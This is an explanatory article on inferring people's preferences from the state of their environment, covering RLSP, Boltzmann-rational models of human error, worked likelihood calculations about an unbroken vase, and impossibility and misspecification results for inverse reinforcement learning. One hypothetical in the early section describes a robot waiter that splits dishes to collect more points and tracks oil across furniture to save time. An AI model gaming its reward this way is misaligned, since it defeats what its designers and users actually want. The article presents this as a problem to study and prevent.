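# Does the State of the World Show What People Want? Inferring Preferences from Environments Shaped by Imperfect People

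## What it means to read preferences from the state of the world

In artificial intelligence research, reading preferences from the state of the world means inferring what people want from how they have left their surroundings, without watching them act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Alice asks her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. A robot that pursues only the goal she named will take the shortest path and knock the vase over, even if it predicts that the vase will break, because nothing in its goal makes a broken vase worse than a whole one.

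Yet the robot can learn something from the room as it finds it, because Alice has been walking around in it for some time and the vase is still whole. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the reasoning in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language companion to the paper. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have broken it by accident at some point. So she most likely cares about keeping it whole, and the robot should walk around it.

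This works only when different preferences would have led to different rooms. Alice's room also has carpets, and walking on a carpet leaves no trace. The room would look the same whether she likes carpets or avoids them, so the robot learns almost nothing about her preference.

### What instructions leave out

The vase illustrates a general weakness of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Such a system ignores anything its designers forgot to include in the reward. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, and more if it is quick. The waiter might track oil across the furniture because cleaning itself takes time, or knock over a cabinet of wine while rushing. It might also split one dish into several small ones to score more points.

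Somebody has to think of each of these problems before anyone can add a rule against it. People are bad at this, according to the two authors, because the preferences in question are already satisfied and nobody has reason to think about them. Few people think about how much they like the wine cabinet upright, for example. But satisfying these preferences has also affected the state of the room, which gives the robot a way to infer them.

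An earlier remedy was to penalise the robot for its impact, meaning the difference between what happens and what would have happened had it done nothing. But people want some impacts. A robot with this penalty, asked for coffee, might go out and buy a cup, because making one would affect the water and the coffee maker. The robot needs to avoid harmful side effects, which are changes outside its task that somebody minds, and to recognise them it has to know something about what people want.

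The problem extends beyond the household robots of the thought experiments to AI agents that make decisions on a person's behalf. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that such agents can go wrong without having any preferences of their own, simply because people cannot fully put theirs into words. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 language models on 205 simulated tasks in which the request left out something the agent could have discovered by looking around. In one task, the agent was asked to delete old documents to free up space, but the largest old files might have had no backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This result shows that capable models could miss relevant information that was available to them. It is a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that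 at least one leading model had failed, and stronger models have come out since.

### States, rewards and policies

A *state* is a full description of an environment at one moment, such as the position of every object in a room. The *dynamics* are how the environment changes, both by itself and in response to actions. For example, dust settles on a vase over time, and the vase breaks permanently if somebody walks into it.

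A *reward function* formally represents a person's preferences by giving each state a number for how much the person wants it. It usually depends on a limited set of *features*, the aspects of a state that might matter. In Alice's room, these include the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and whether someone is at a particular door. Shah and colleagues take the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, so learning what Alice wants means estimating the weights. A large negative weight on broken vases means that she minds them a lot.

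A *policy* specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. (Economists use the word for taxes and regulations, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices.) Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense.

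IRL normally draws on plenty of observed behaviour. In what Rawat and Rust believe is its largest published application, Barnes and colleagues fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Even with that much data, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. A preference is *identifiable* only if unlimited data would determine it uniquely.

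A robot that looks at Alice's room sees none of her trips, only where everything ended up. It has to reconstruct what she might have done, and many histories could have led to the same room. The 2019 algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable across all those histories. The result is the *inferred reward*, as opposed to the *specified reward*, the goal somebody explicitly gave the robot.

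### How this differs from revealed preference

Economists have been inferring what people want from how they behave for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) traces the radical version of this approach to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without referring to mental states. On the simplest definition, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y.

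That definition requires a set of options to choose from. An economist who watches someone pick chocolate over vanilla knows what the options were, but the robot in Alice's room has to guess. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, cover both cases by treating a state as a person's implicit choice from all the states she could have brought about. For example, someone who lined up the shoes by the entrance could have left them in a heap. Jeon and colleagues also warn that if an observer guesses the set of options wrong, it draws worse conclusions about the reward.

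Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a person's choices reflect what they want. To be helpful, a robot must instead treat a preference as a state of mind that leads to action only in combination with beliefs, and sometimes fails to. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. A child's choice of ice cream is a fair guide to both. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may just be confused about risk. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as safer than a diversified fund.

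Beshears and colleagues list several circumstances that make the two kinds of preference differ, including complexity, marketing and passive choice, where people go along with a default that someone else set. Passive choice is a particular worry when inferring preferences from states rather than actions, since a state can persist for years because nobody did anything.

### Five claims inside one assumption

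The *optimisation assumption* is that the observed state is largely the result of people acting to get what they want. It bundles together five claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

- People had the opportunity to change the state.
- Their actions served what they want, with at most random error.
- One person acted, or everyone who acted shared a goal.
- Their preferences were stable.
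- The observer knows how the world changes by itself and which features matter.

Opportunity is the easiest factor to overlook. A vase in a room that Alice never enters will stay whole whatever she thinks of vases. A tenant who can't afford repairs may hate the cracked window they live with. People can also like a state that they did nothing to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which everyone wants. Their algorithm would not infer this preference because nobody put the oxygen there.

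As for error, Shah and colleagues do not suppose that Alice is perfect. They model her as *Boltzmann-rational*: she chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. When two actions are about equally good she picks almost at random, and when one is far better she nearly always takes it. Jeon and colleagues write this model with a single number for how rational the person is, which a robot could turn down for a clumsier Alice. (Economists often read the same formula differently, as Rawat and Rust explain. On their reading the person chooses well, for reasons the observer cannot see, and only looks random from outside.)

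Turning that number down makes Alice more erratic, but it never makes her wrong in a consistent direction, as real people often are. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) deals with two such *systematic biases*, false beliefs and strong temptations, and presents an algorithm that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Human judges given the same simple scenarios also attributed odd choices to false beliefs and temptation, rather than to unexplainable error. Random error makes a room weaker evidence of what its owner wants, while a systematic bias can make it evidence for something she does not want. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020) about a different paper, Shah called the assumption that humans are optimal "clearly false".

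RLSP models a single person, Alice. In a shared kitchen where one flatmate leaves pans on the stove and another puts them away, the position of the pans depends on who was there last, and there may be no single set of preferences that explains it. The inference about vases may still hold. Shah and Krasheninnikov expect people to differ mainly in the tasks they pursue and to agree on much of what should stay as it is. If they are right, a room that several people use could still be decent evidence about what not to break, even if it is poor evidence about what to do next.

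Preferences can change slowly or quickly. When they change slowly, the state of the world can mix old preferences with current ones. For example, a house full of equipment for hobbies its owner has given up reflects both what she wants now and what she wanted ten years ago. A person's behaviour can also change while her preferences stay the same, because she is still learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent (2026)* notes that earlier work assumed a person's policy was fixed over time, even when it modelled people as uncertain or suboptimal.

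A person's preferences can reverse between planning and acting. Beshears and colleagues give an example in which a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. When she plans ahead, the task is worth −2 + 3 = 1, so she decides to do it. When the time comes to act, the cost counts in full but the benefit still counts half, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she puts it off. If the task is clearing out the garage, the garage stays full, even though she sincerely intends to clear it next weekend. It is not obvious which of her two preferences a robot should infer from the full garage.

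The robot also needs to know the environment's dynamics, or it cannot separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. If it does not know that dust settles by itself, it may infer from a dusty vase that somebody wanted the vase dusty. The features matter just as much. If none of them represents broken vases, the robot will never learn that people want to avoid breaking vases, however many intact ones it sees. Shah and colleagues gave their robot the dynamics and a set of hand-coded features, and they call both assumptions unrealistic.

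A false claim does damage when the robot's model of human behaviour does not match how people behave, a mismatch called *misspecification*. Suppose Alice never enters the back room, which has a vase in it. A robot that knows this will infer nothing about her preferences from the vase, but one that believes she crosses the room every day will wrongly infer that she has been careful to avoid it.

### A strong reading and a weak one

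"The state reflects what people want" can mean two things. On the strong reading, the state is already the best that people could want, so any change would make it worse and the ideal robot would do nothing. This is hard to reconcile with owning a household robot, since a chore is, as Shah and Krasheninnikov say, a way in which people want their house to be different from how it is.

On the weak reading, the state is evidence about what people want, which requires much less of them. For Alice's vase to count as evidence, unbroken vases only have to be more common in the rooms of people who care about them than in those of people who don't. This is usually true even if people like Alice are clumsy, forgetful and behind on their housework. It fails when something other than her wishes, such as a bias or a lack of opportunity, would make the same room just as likely if she had the opposite preference.

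The paper describes the state as "already optimized for what humans want", a phrase also used in an earlier workshop version, *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*. The phrase leans towards the strong reading, but the paper defends the weak one. It presents the state as an additional source of information about preferences, most useful for learning what not to do, and says that doing nothing is often, though not always, among the robot's better options. It adds the inferred reward to the specified reward instead of using the inferred reward alone, and says that ideally the robot would ask Alice when the two conflict. In the paper's example of a conflict, the inferred reward gives the robot no reason to tidy a messy room, although Alice's instructions might.

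The mathematics of RLSP does bring back the strong reading. RLSP assumes that Alice was pursuing her reward and ended up in the state the robot sees, so the reward it infers will very likely rate that state as the best one available, as Shah and colleagues note. A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would therefore act as though the strong reading were true and leave the mess where it is.

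## How a preference is inferred from a single state

RLSP turns the reasoning about Alice's vase into a calculation. Shah and Krasheninnikov first describe a cruder procedure that would take far too long to run. It goes through every possible reward function, simulates what Alice would do if she had it, and checks whether she would leave the room as the robot finds it. The reward functions that pass are the candidates for what she wants. RLSP replaces the yes-or-no check with a probability and searches for the best reward function instead of trying them all.

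### From a reward function to a room

Shah and colleagues write the reward of a state s as

r(s) = θ·f(s)

This is the weighted sum of the state's features, where f(s) lists the value of each feature and θ lists the weights. Suppose the features are the number of broken vases, with a weight of −3, and whether Alice is at the door (1 if she is, 0 if not), with a weight of 1. A state in which she is at the door and one vase is broken is then worth −3 + 1 = −2.

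Alice collects this reward at every time step, so she has reason to look ahead. The model gives each action a value, Q, which is the reward of the current state plus the value of the future she can expect after that action. Her probability of choosing an action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

p(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / sum of exp(Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′

Boltzmann rationality specifies how much more often a person takes better actions. If one action is better than another by 1 unit, she takes it 2.7 times as often, and if it is better by 3 units, she takes it 20 times as often.

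Gleave and Toyer describe an advantage of the formula in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022): it gives every action some probability, so a single mistake cannot rule out the true reward function. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by supposing we know only that Alice's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. The Boltzmann formula is then the description of her choices that assumes nothing further (technically, the one with maximum entropy), and the further she falls short, the lower her rationality number. This makes the formula a reasonable default for an observer who knows little about Alice, but the derivation is not evidence that people's mistakes follow this pattern.

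Once the robot can predict Alice's actions, it can work out how probable any particular past is. It multiplies together the probability of the starting state, of each action she took, and of each change in the room that followed. But the robot sees only s₀, the state in which her past ended. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

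It then looks for the weights θ that make this sum as large as possible.

Gleave and Toyer prove that in a world without chance events and with a known starting state, the probability of a past is proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. So a room is probable if the pasts leading to it earn a lot of reward, or if there are many of them. A person who doesn't care how the room ends up will usually leave it in the kind of state that most pasts lead to, so the room is evidence of preferences when its state is of a kind that few pasts lead to.

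The idea of summing over unseen pasts is slightly older than RLSP. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) asked what an observer can learn from a summary of a person's behaviour when the behaviour itself is hidden. In their example, a woman chooses her route to work partly for the scenery, and the observer knows only how long the trip took. The duration can still reveal something about her taste in scenery if the prettier routes take longer. Earlier methods could not use such data because they needed the path, or at least totals of the features along it. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also identified the main difficulty, which is that there can be an enormous number of possible paths. RLSP is a special case of their problem in which the summary is the final state.

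### The search for the weights

RLSP finds the weights by gradient ascent. It starts with a guess and computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of s₀ fastest. It then changes the weights slightly in that direction and repeats.

In ordinary IRL, where the observer has watched the whole past, the gradient is a simple comparison. Add up the features along the past that really happened. Then add up the features that Alice would produce, on average, if she acted on the currently guessed weights, and subtract this total from the first. If the real Alice broke fewer vases than the simulated one, the weight on broken vases goes down. (Where chance plays a part, the exact formula also corrects for luck, since Alice could not know in advance how each action would turn out.)

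RLSP has no real past to compare with. Instead, it computes the IRL gradient for every past that could have led to the observed room and takes a weighted average:

gradient for s₀ = sum of p(past | s₀, θ) × (IRL gradient for that past)

The algorithm weights each possible past by its probability given the room and the current guess about Alice's reward. Because these probabilities depend on the guess, the algorithm has to recompute them after every step.

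*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes each step as adjusting the reward to favour the behaviour that must have produced the room over the behaviour that the current guess predicts. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken. Every past reconstructed backwards from the room contains an intact vase, because a broken one could not have become whole again. But when Alice is simulated forwards from the same starting point with a desire to break the vase, she breaks it. This mismatch lowers the reward for broken vases. When the backward and forward simulations contain the same features on average, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

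Even a toy world has too many possible pasts to list. With five actions available at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion sequences of actions. Shah and colleagues use dynamic programming instead. Their algorithm moves through time one step at a time and stores, for each state, the probability that Alice has reached it and a running total for the gradient. Pasts that reach the same state can then share the rest of the calculation. This works only if the world is small enough to store these values for every state, so larger environments needed a different algorithm, Deep RLSP.

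The method outputs a single best guess at the reward function. Shah and colleagues also derived a version that samples many plausible reward functions, but it was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. A range of plausible weights would show the robot which of Alice's preferences it is unsure about and should ask her about, which a single guess cannot do.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose Alice has crossed her room five times. Each time she had two equally long routes, and one of them would have broken the vase. The robot finds the vase intact, which is evidence about her preferences.

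If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she picks each route half the time. The probability that the vase survives all five trips is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031.

Now suppose she cares about the vase, and breaking it reduces her reward by 3 units. On each trip, the probability that she takes the route that breaks it is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.0474. The vase survives five trips with probability 0.9526⁵ = 0.784.

An intact vase is therefore 0.784/0.031 ≈ 25 times as probable if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the observation favours one hypothesis over the other. A robot that started with even odds should now be 96% confident that she cares, while one that started out thinking only one person in 26 cares about vases should now be at even odds. If Alice instead wanted the vase broken as strongly as she might want it intact, the probability of its surviving would have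 been about one in four million.

This version models each trip as a separate choice based only on its immediate result. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) still uses this simplification to estimate which values would explain a language model's actions. In full RLSP, Alice also looks ahead. If a broken vase lowers her reward by 3 units at every remaining step, and she can still use both routes after breaking it, the vase survives with probability 0.948 and the ratio rises to 30. The ratio can never exceed 32, however much she cares, because an indifferent Alice would still leave the vase whole once in 32 times.

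The result depends heavily on where the vase stands. In the table below, the route that breaks the vase varies, but Alice still makes five trips and still values the vase at either 3 units or zero.

| Route that breaks the vase | Vase survives if she is indifferent | Vase survives if she cares | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that she cares, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
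| A detour that costs her 3 units | 0.784 | 0.988 | 1.3 | 56% |
| As long as the other route | 0.031 | 0.784 | 25 | 96% |
| A shortcut that saves her 1 unit | 0.0014 | 0.530 | 377 | 99.7% |

If no route passes the vase, the robot learns nothing from finding it intact, however long it has stood there. If the only route past it is a long detour, the robot learns very little, because Alice would rarely have gone that way anyway. The evidence is stronger the more chances Alice had to break the vase and passed up, so it is strongest when breaking the vase would have been convenient.

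The same reasoning applies to anything that takes effort. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a basket of apples near an apple tree. The basket would rarely end up full unless somebody wanted the apples picked, so a robot can infer that Alice wants to harvest apples, which is a task to carry out rather than something to leave alone. Still, in the dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah concludes from a theoretical analysis that final states are particularly well suited to revealing what should not change. This may be because the evidence builds up without Alice doing anything special, as each trip she makes across the room without breaking the vase is further evidence that she wants it intact.

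How much Alice cares about the vase is harder to infer than whether she cares. The search starts with a penalty of zero for breaking it. At that penalty, the simulated Alice takes the route that breaks the vase on an average of 2.5 of her five trips, but she never takes it in the reconstructed pasts, so the search raises the penalty. At a penalty of 3, the simulated Alice still takes that route an average of 0.24 times in five trips, so the penalty rises further. It would keep rising forever, because a larger penalty always makes an unbroken vase a little more probable.

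Shah and colleagues prevent this with a prior, a starting assumption that very large weights are improbable. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the search in this example stops at a penalty of about 1.2. With a standard deviation of 3, it stops at about 2.7. The room determines the direction of the preference, but the estimated strength of the preference depends partly on the prior. That strength matters when the robot has to choose between protecting the vase and taking a quicker route to the door.

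### The state as an implicit choice

Jeon and colleagues use a simpler formula for the same inference. They treat Alice as if she had chosen the final state directly from all the states she could have left behind. The value of each option is the average reward of the pasts that end in it, and she chooses among the options in the Boltzmann way:

p(s₀ | r) = exp(β × average reward of pasts ending in s₀) / sum of the same expression over all states she could have chosen

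Here β measures how rational she is. The formula is useful because it has the same form for many kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues use it for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons between two options, and even somebody switching the robot off. If these signals are independent given the reward, a robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with the evidence from Alice's room as one of the factors.

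Jeon and colleagues' implicit-choice formula gives quite a different answer from the original in the vase example, although they describe the two as almost the same. If the vase can only end up whole or broken, an indifferent Alice chooses each with probability 0.5 under the implicit-choice formula, whether she has crossed the room five times or five hundred. Caring about the vase can at most double the probability that it ends up whole, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds 2, and a robot that starts at even odds never becomes more than 67% confident that she cares.

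RLSP reaches 25 because it counts each possible past separately. Five trips with two routes each make 32 possible pasts, and only one of them leaves the vase whole. The implicit-choice formula averages over the 31 pasts that break the vase and treats the result as a single option. Describing the states in finer detail would recover much of the evidence. If the vase could break in 31 distinguishable ways, each would count as a separate option, and an indifferent Alice would again leave it whole only once in 32 times. But it seems wrong for the robot's confidence to depend on how many patterns of shards it can tell apart. Counting pasts is the better model for accidental damage, because people don't choose accidents from a set of options.

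To infer Alice's preferences, the robot has to know what she could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) defines her options as the states she could have reached in the time available. If no route passes the vase, she could not have broken it, so the robot learns nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. If the robot wrongly counted breaking the vase as an option, it would infer that she had chosen to avoid it.

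Freedman and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she compared both packets will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They also simulated such errors about the available options in small grid worlds, using demonstrated routes instead of final states. In most of the randomised trials, the error did not affect the robot's performance, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

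### Why the robot has to know how the world works

RLSP uses the dynamics to determine which pasts could have ended in the observed room and how probable each of them is. It also uses them to predict Alice's behaviour, on the assumption that she foresaw the consequences of her actions as well as the robot does. She could have avoided the vase on purpose only if she knew it would break.

The vase example assumed dynamics in which broken vases stay broken. Suppose instead that a housekeeper replaces any broken vase before Alice's next trip. A whole vase then shows only that she did not break it on her last trip. The likelihood ratio falls from 25 to 1.9, and the robot's confidence falls from 96% to 66%. The room looks the same in both cases, but what the robot may conclude depends on whether broken vases are replaced, which it cannot see from the room.

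If its model of the environment's dynamics is correct, RLSP automatically discounts changes that nobody caused on purpose. Anything that happens under almost every reward function, such as dust settling, barely changes the likelihood ratio, so RLSP gives it little weight.

The robot also needs some idea of when and where Alice started. One trip past the vase gives a ratio of 1.9 and ten trips give about 630, so it matters whether she moved in yesterday or last month. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. The robot should reconstruct different flights depending on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo.

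None of this knowledge can come from the observed state because, as Shah and Krasheninnikov point out, nobody can learn how the world works from a single snapshot. A robot without a model of the dynamics would have to build one while acting and revise its view of Alice's past as the model improved. At best, the snapshot can show that some part of a robot's model is wrong, if no past the robot considers possible leads to the room it observes.

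### Why the features matter

Even perfect knowledge of the dynamics would leave too many reward functions to choose from. This is a general problem in IRL. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer warn that many other differences do change the best policy, sometimes only in situations that the observer has never seen. For a robot that has seen only one state, that includes nearly every situation.

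Some of the reward functions that fit the data are degenerate, meaning that they give no useful information. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski mention the reward function that is zero everywhere. If we assume that a person acts optimally, this function fits any behaviour, because every action is equally good. The Boltzmann model mostly rules it out, because an Alice with no preferences would wander at random and would have left the vase whole only 3% of the time.

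A more dangerous degenerate reward for RLSP gives 1 to the exact state the robot observed and 0 to every other state. Scaled up enough, this reward fits the observation very well, because an Alice who wanted exactly this arrangement of the room would bring it about and keep it that way. Lindner and colleagues expect that a neural network free to represent any reward function would probably learn a reward like this, because a single state contains too little information to show which of its features matter.

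Such a reward is useless to the robot. It is the same for all other states, so breaking the vase is no worse than moving a cushion an inch. The robot's position is also part of the state, so the robot loses the reward as soon as it sets off for the purple door and then has no reason to walk around the vase.

Features prevent the degenerate reward, which values only the observed state, by forcing the robot to generalise. If the reward can depend only on the number of broken vases, on carpets and on doors, no choice of weights can single out one arrangement of the room. Whatever the robot learns about a vase applies to every state with a whole vase in it, including states it has never seen. This protection depends on which features are listed, because a feature that equals 1 in the observed state and 0 elsewhere would make the degenerate reward possible again.

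So part of what looks like an inference from the room is knowledge that somebody supplied beforehand. Whoever writes the list of features decides what Alice might care about, and the room only helps to settle which of those things she likes or dislikes. This is much easier than discovering her preferences from nothing. A successful inference is therefore evidence about the method and the features together.

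Lindner and colleagues reduce this dependence by having a neural network learn the features from other data about the environment. The reward is still a weighted sum of those features. The network can learn only regularities present in the data. For the simple grid worlds of the 2019 paper, they used the hand-written features again, because nothing in those worlds distinguishes a door from any other location as a place where Alice might want to go.

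## What can be proved when people are not rational

The likelihood ratio of 25 for Alice's intact vase depended on an exact description of her mistakes, and a different description would support a different conclusion from the same room. Under the description used, if breaking the vase is 3 units worse for her, she takes the route that breaks it about once in 21 trips. Real people may be far more careless, or they may avoid a vase for reasons unrelated to it.

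### The vase calculation with a less reliable Alice

Suppose Alice minds a broken vase as much as before but is so careless that she acts as if it were only 0.3 units worse than an intact one. On each trip, her probability of taking the route that breaks the vase is now 1/(1 + e^0.3) = 0.426. The vase survives five trips with probability 0.574⁵ = 0.063, compared with 0.031 if she is indifferent. The likelihood ratio falls from 25 to 2, so a robot that started at even odds should be 67% confident that she cares, down from 96%.

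Now suppose Alice is as careful as she was originally, but there is a 30% chance that she always walks round the vase from habit, whether or not she cares about it. She may have learned that route before the vase was there. The vase survives with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.784 = 0.849 if she cares and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.031 = 0.322 if she doesn't, a ratio of 2.6.

Carelessness and habit weaken the evidence by about the same amount after five trips, but not after many. Carelessness is random error, which slows the robot's learning, but a careless Alice is still a little more likely to spare the vase on each trip if she cares about it, so the evidence builds up. A vase still whole after 23 trips would give a ratio of 24, although even if she cares, she would have broken it by then in all but about three cases in a million. A possible habit is a systematic tendency, and it limits how much the robot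 can ever learn, because the ratio can never exceed 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, however many trips she makes.

In both cases the robot knew how Alice errs. Suppose instead that she is careless but the robot, not knowing this, still assumes a weight of 3. She breaks the vase within five trips 94% of the time. If she does, the robot's confidence that she cares about the vase falls from 50% to 18%, because its model gives a caring Alice a 21.6% chance of breaking it and an indifferent Alice a 96.9% chance. With the right model, its confidence would fall only to 49%, because somebody this careless would probably break the vase whether or not she cared about it.

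More data makes this mistake worse. Suppose Alice has ten rooms, each with a vase she has passed five times, and nine of the vases are broken. A robot with the right model would put the odds at about 3 to 2 that she cares, since an indifferent person would be less likely to leave even one vase whole. The robot that assumes a weight of 3 would put the odds at about 30,000 to 1 that she doesn't.

This robot considered only two possibilities, a weight of 3 and a weight of zero. If it could choose any weight, it would estimate a small positive number from the ten rooms. It would correctly infer that Alice prefers her vases whole, but underestimate how much she cares by a factor of about ten. No number of rooms could correct this error, because Alice would behave in exactly the same way if she cared less and were more careful.

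### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this trade-off between what a person wants and how well she pursues it has no natural limit. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of her rationality and biases. They assume an observer who knows the environment and exactly what the person would do in every state, which is more than any real observer could know. A pair (p, R) explains her policy π if p(R) = π.

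Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner leads from that reward to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is meets this condition. So if Alice could have any planner, her stepping round her vase is consistent with her loving it, hating it or having no opinion of it.

A robot in this position cannot guarantee a good result by acting cautiously. Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for robots with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the robot does, Alice might have a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the robot must either break the vase or spare it, and Alice gains 1 unit from one outcome and loses 1 from the other. If the robot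 picks the wrong outcome, its regret is 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever outcome she prefers, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

The usual remedy when too many explanations fit the data is to prefer the simplest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair that explains Alice's policy can compute the policy from it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines of code to build any of these three absurd explanations:

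| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Outputs π whatever the reward | She wants nothing and acts like a machine |
| 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| −1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She is perfectly irrational and hates everything she does |

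All three explain her behaviour about as simply as possible. The rational one corresponds to the degenerate reward for RLSP that assigns value only to the observed state. A robot that believed the irrational one would try to stop Alice from doing whatever she normally does.

The true explanation is probably more complex than these, though Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this rather than prove it. They argue that a true account of a person must contain a lot of detail about her biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for Alice, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

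They do prove that simplicity cannot distinguish the true explanation from its exact opposite. Reverse Alice's reward function, and also reverse her planner so that it pursues the opposite of any reward it is given. The two reversals cancel out, so her policy stays the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. On this account she longs to see the vase smashed and fails on nearly every trip. Nobody would believe it, but neither her behaviour nor a preference for simplicity gives the robot a reason to reject it. (All of these results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could always invent a language in which a favourite explanation has a very short name.)

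### Why a room cannot reveal more than the behaviour behind it

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows Alice's whole policy, but a robot in her room has less information because it sees only the result of her actions. When RLSP calculates the probability of a room, Alice's reward function affects the calculation only through the probabilities of her actions. If two explanations predict the same policy, they also predict every possible room with the same probability, so seeing the room can't help the robot choose between them.

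Any ambiguity that remains when an observer knows all of Alice's behaviour therefore remains when it sees only her room. The room can also leave more things ambiguous. For instance, a camera would show whether she goes out of her way to walk on the carpets, but the room would not. So proofs that something cannot be learned from behaviour also apply to rooms, but proofs that something *can* be learned may not.

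Seeing a person in different circumstances removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose somebody moves the vase onto Alice's usual route after five trips, and it is still whole after five more. Habit can no longer explain this, because if Alice always took her usual route, she would have broken the vase on the first trip after the move. The likelihood ratio rises from 2.6 to about 630.

More generally, demonstrations in one environment only partly determine a reward function, but two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to determine the rest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result with an algorithm that chooses which environment to watch a person in next. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

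However, Villin and colleagues assume that the person acts optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness. If she doesn't, their guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far she falls short of optimal. New environments also don't rule out the reversed Alice, who pursues the opposite of what she wants in every environment. Moving the vase was informative because the robot had already ruled out the reversed Alice and was considering only an Alice who cares about the vase, one who is indifferent to it and one who acts from habit.

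### Which wrong models still give the right answer

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer assumes nothing about how people plan. In practice, an IRL algorithm commits to a particular model, which is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong it can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They give the algorithm unlimited data, so that it knows the person's policy exactly, and they analyse three common models:

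- *Optimality*: the person only ever takes the best actions.
- *Boltzmann rationality*: she chooses as Alice does in RLSP.
- *Maximal causal entropy*: she collects reward while also keeping her behaviour as random as possible. This suits somebody who allows for her own mistakes, and who might choose a direct train over a slightly faster journey with connections she could miss.

An inferred reward can be right in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, it has the same best policies as the true reward, which is enough if the robot can carry out one of them. In the stronger sense, it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, which matters if the robot has to choose among imperfect policies.

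| Assumed model | Errors in the model that leave the best policies right | Errors in the model that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; even a correct model does not recover the ranking |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong level of rationality |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

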